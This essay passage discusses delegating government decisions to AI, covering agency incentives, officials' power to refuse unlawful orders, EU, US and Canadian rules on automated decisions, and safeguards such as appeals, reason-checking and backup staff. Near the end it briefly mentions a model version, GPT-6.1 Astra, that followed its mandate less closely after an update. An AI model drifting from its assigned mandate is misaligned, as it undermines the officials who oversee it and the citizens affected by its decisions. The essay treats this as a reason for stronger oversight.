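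König and Wenzelburger accept algorithms for choosing means when the goal is stable and unambiguous and similar decisions recur often. The German city of Mannheim analyses which social factors affect pupils' success and uses the results in its policies, and some Danish municipalities predict where elderly people will need help. But König and Wenzelburger admit that even these decisions involve value judgements, because someone has to decide exactly what to optimise and how good is good enough. Politicians may also interfere with the evidence, as some did before the 2015 world fair when they meddled with a dashboard of data about Milan to make the city look better.

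The technocrat's problem separates the ends, W(y), from the means, x, which assumes that people care about the means only for their results. They often care about the means too. Suppose better street lighting and searching teenagers would reduce robberies by the same amount at the same cost. A system told only to reduce robberies would rank them equally, but most parents would care which one was chosen. The true objective is closer to W(x, y), so choosing x is partly a choice of values. Officials can add the number of searches to the outcomes, but only if they have thought of it.

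People also work out what they want by seeing what a goal would require. A parliament that asks for the fewest possible deaths in an epidemic may realise that it wanted something else when it learns that this means a year without school.

The separation between means and ends is therefore a matter of degree, and a government can test how well it holds for a particular decision. Officials could run the system under every interpretation of the goal that ministers and the opposition consider reasonable. If the same option comes out best each time, the choice is mostly one of means. Otherwise, the remaining choice is one of ends and should go to an elected official or a body that elected officials have authorised to make it. The result depends on which interpretations are tested, so the contractor shouldn't choose them.

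Interest-rate decisions do worse on this test than their reputation suggests. In the example of the central bank facing 4 per cent inflation, the best rate rise depended on how much weight the bank gave to unemployment. Democracies tolerate this because the law ranks the goals at least roughly (the European Central Bank's treaty puts price stability first) and because committee members have to defend their votes. The need to defend votes is a further reason to keep people on the committee.

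### Caputo and Broughel on agencies' incentives

Legislatures have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do and may want something different. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) drew on American administrative law to suggest how people might supervise AI in the same position. He was writing about governing AI itself, but the advice applies more widely. He suggested delegating for a limited purpose, excluding some subjects altogether, and letting the public comment. He also suggested requiring reasons and a fixed procedure, because a judge who can't tell whether an agency's answer is right can still check whether it considered the evidence.

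Caputo later argued in the magazine Pax Machina that AI could improve bureaucracy and make it easier to scrutinise. The economist James Broughel (2026) objected in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that Caputo had modelled the production function but not "the objective functions", meaning what officials want. If officials' incentives stay the same, better tools may only give them better-looking justifications for decisions they would have made anyway.

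His main example is the public comments that American agencies must consider before they make a rule. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Comments were valuable partly because they were hard to write, so a detailed one suggested that the sender knew the subject and had something at stake. AI removes that signal. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments, 300 of them from informed people. If AI adds 9,000 plausible ones, the informed share falls from 30 per cent to 3. The agency may then stop reading closely, and informed people may stop writing. Mass-produced comments were a problem even before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 decision about internet regulation were fake.

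Caputo conceded in a note on the reply that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks Congress, courts and the public could use AI to oversee agencies directly, which would change officials' incentives. He is probably right about anything that leaves a record, though no model can recover a motive that nobody wrote down. An outside group with access to 10,000 benefit decisions, for example, could use a model to find the ones that contradict the agency's own rules, a task that would take volunteers years.

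Broughel's remedy is to hold agencies accountable for outcomes. This is vulnerable to Campbell's law, since officials judged on an outcome have a reason to distort the figures. The Emirati government already judges its ministers on how fast they adopt AI, so they will probably report figures that make adoption look fast.

### Officials who can refuse

Officials who want something different from their superiors can sometimes prevent abuses of power. In September 1972, President Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of the president's political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. A machine learning system that chose which tax returns to audit would have accepted the names as easily as any other data.

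*It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* compares the civil service to ballast. A new president's orders often have little effect until thousands of public servants change what they do, and their numbers and continuity slow that change. If AI did their work, a president could change how the government behaves at once.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considered what would happen if AI matched skilled people at nearly every mental task. Bullock and colleagues saw advantages for democracy, including agencies that carry out the legislature's wishes more faithfully, but feared that control would pass to very few people. Officials have traditionally weighed moral considerations, accepted personal responsibility and stayed loyal to the public interest, and Bullock and colleagues were unsure that AI could do the same.

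Discretion also matters in enforcing minor laws. Bullock and colleagues cite Tesla's self-driving software, which let cars roll slowly through empty junctions instead of stopping. Police generally tolerate this from human drivers, but Tesla recalled the software in 2022 after the American road safety regulator objected. Perfect enforcement can turn a law that people accept into one they find oppressive. For the narrower AI systems already in use, the research that Bullock and colleagues review recommends full autonomy only for clear, repetitive and fairly simple tasks.

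Fewer officials also means fewer chances for someone to object. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 300 inspectors, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 99.8 per cent. If five engineers can carry out the order instead, the chance is under 10 per cent. Real officials influence one another, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it would still be large. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* points out that autocrats would like to get rid of unreliable subordinates for this reason. They will still need a small technical staff, so a few people would keep some power to refuse.

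It makes sense to have people decide when the state detains someone, opens an investigation into a named person or cuts off an income, and to let software handle more of the rest. Officials can refuse bad orders, but they also refuse to do things they should. For decades, registrars in the American South used their discretion to keep Black citizens off the electoral roll, and a machine applying the law evenly would have been far better. Nobody can design a civil service that resists only bad orders. Still, a bad registrar harms one county until a court or a new law stops him, whereas a bad order to a central system can affect a million files before anyone has read it.

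Officials who make these decisions also need to feel responsible for them. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between officials and a system. They argue that this results from how institutions design the technology and the work around it, and that AI does not make it inevitable. A ministry can prevent some of it by requiring a named official to sign every refusal, as long as that official has the time and the power to decline to sign.

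### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. But a national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, so the article doesn't prevent a government from automating decisions about benefits.

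Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A benefits agency whose staff nearly always follow a score could therefore fall under Article 22 even if a person signs every letter. The second judgment, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh her rights against it.

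The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even when a system is built for oversight, review often fails in practice, and Spatola warns that it can become "procedural theater".

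In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling federal agencies to speed up their use of AI. The guidance also sets minimum rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the government listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot. The next president could easily replace the guidance, which itself replaced a memo from the Biden administration.

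Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, adjusts the safeguards to the harm a decision could do. A federal department fills in a published questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, ranging from brief, easily reversed effects to permanent ones. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision and the department must have a backup plan for when the system is unavailable. This is the most sensible of the four regimes because it doesn't use people's limited time on trivial cases, though its weakness is that departments assess themselves.

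These rules mainly protect individuals from decisions about them. Article 22 would not stop a finance ministry from copying its tax schedule from a simulation, or a health minister from closing every school because a model recommended it. Such choices fall under ordinary constitutional law, which requires a parliament to vote on the tax and a minister to defend the closure. Neither requirement obliges the minister to disclose how much of the decision came from the system. A short law could require this disclosure at almost no cost.

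### Appeals, reasons, expiry dates and backup staff

An appeal should go to a person who can overturn the decision, and the claimant should keep her payments until the appeal is decided. Even then, an appeal may help only the person who makes it, as happened with Robodebt's tribunal rulings. When an appeal reveals a fault in the rule or the system, the agency should have to find and correct every similar case, a task software does very well.

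Reasons are useful only if they are true. Caputo notes that courts in the United States expect an agency to defend a decision on the grounds it relied on, not on a justification made up later. A language model can write a letter that gives a convincing but false reason for a refusal, but an agency can check the reason. If the reason given is that the family's income was £300 too high, an official can lower the income in the file by £400 and run the case again. If the system still refuses the claim, the reason was false or incomplete. The agency could run this check automatically on a sample of letters every week. It would also help the agency comply with the law, because the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian case that telling people how different data would have changed the result might count as a good explanation.

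Both an objective and the permission to use a system should have expiry dates. The permission should also lapse when the supplier makes a major update, since a newer version may follow its mandate less closely, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The agency would then have to show again that the system works. Agencies under pressure to automate may treat renewal as a formality, so someone outside the agency should check the evidence. A report from Georgetown Law (2026) proposes an Office of Government Integrity that would oversee American agencies' use of technical systems and data, and disclose misuse.

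None of this matters much if the agency can't manage without the system. Suppose the system decides 4,000 benefit cases a week, and an official needs an hour to decide one by hand. Deciding them all by hand would take about 107 full-time staff. If the agency has kept only 20, they can decide 750 a week, and the backlog would reach 13,000 after four weeks. A minister who discovered a serious fault would have to choose between letting the wrong decisions continue and leaving most cases undecided, and would be strongly tempted to leave the system on.

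The agency could keep only enough of the 107 people to decide urgent claims, such as those from families with no other income. For the others, it could have a simple rule ready, such as continuing last month's payment until someone can look at the case. The staff should decide some real cases by hand every week, because people forget how to do work they only watch. They would cost much more than the software, and a finance ministry looking for savings will want to cut them first. But without them, the minister would have the authority to switch the system off and little practical ability to do it.
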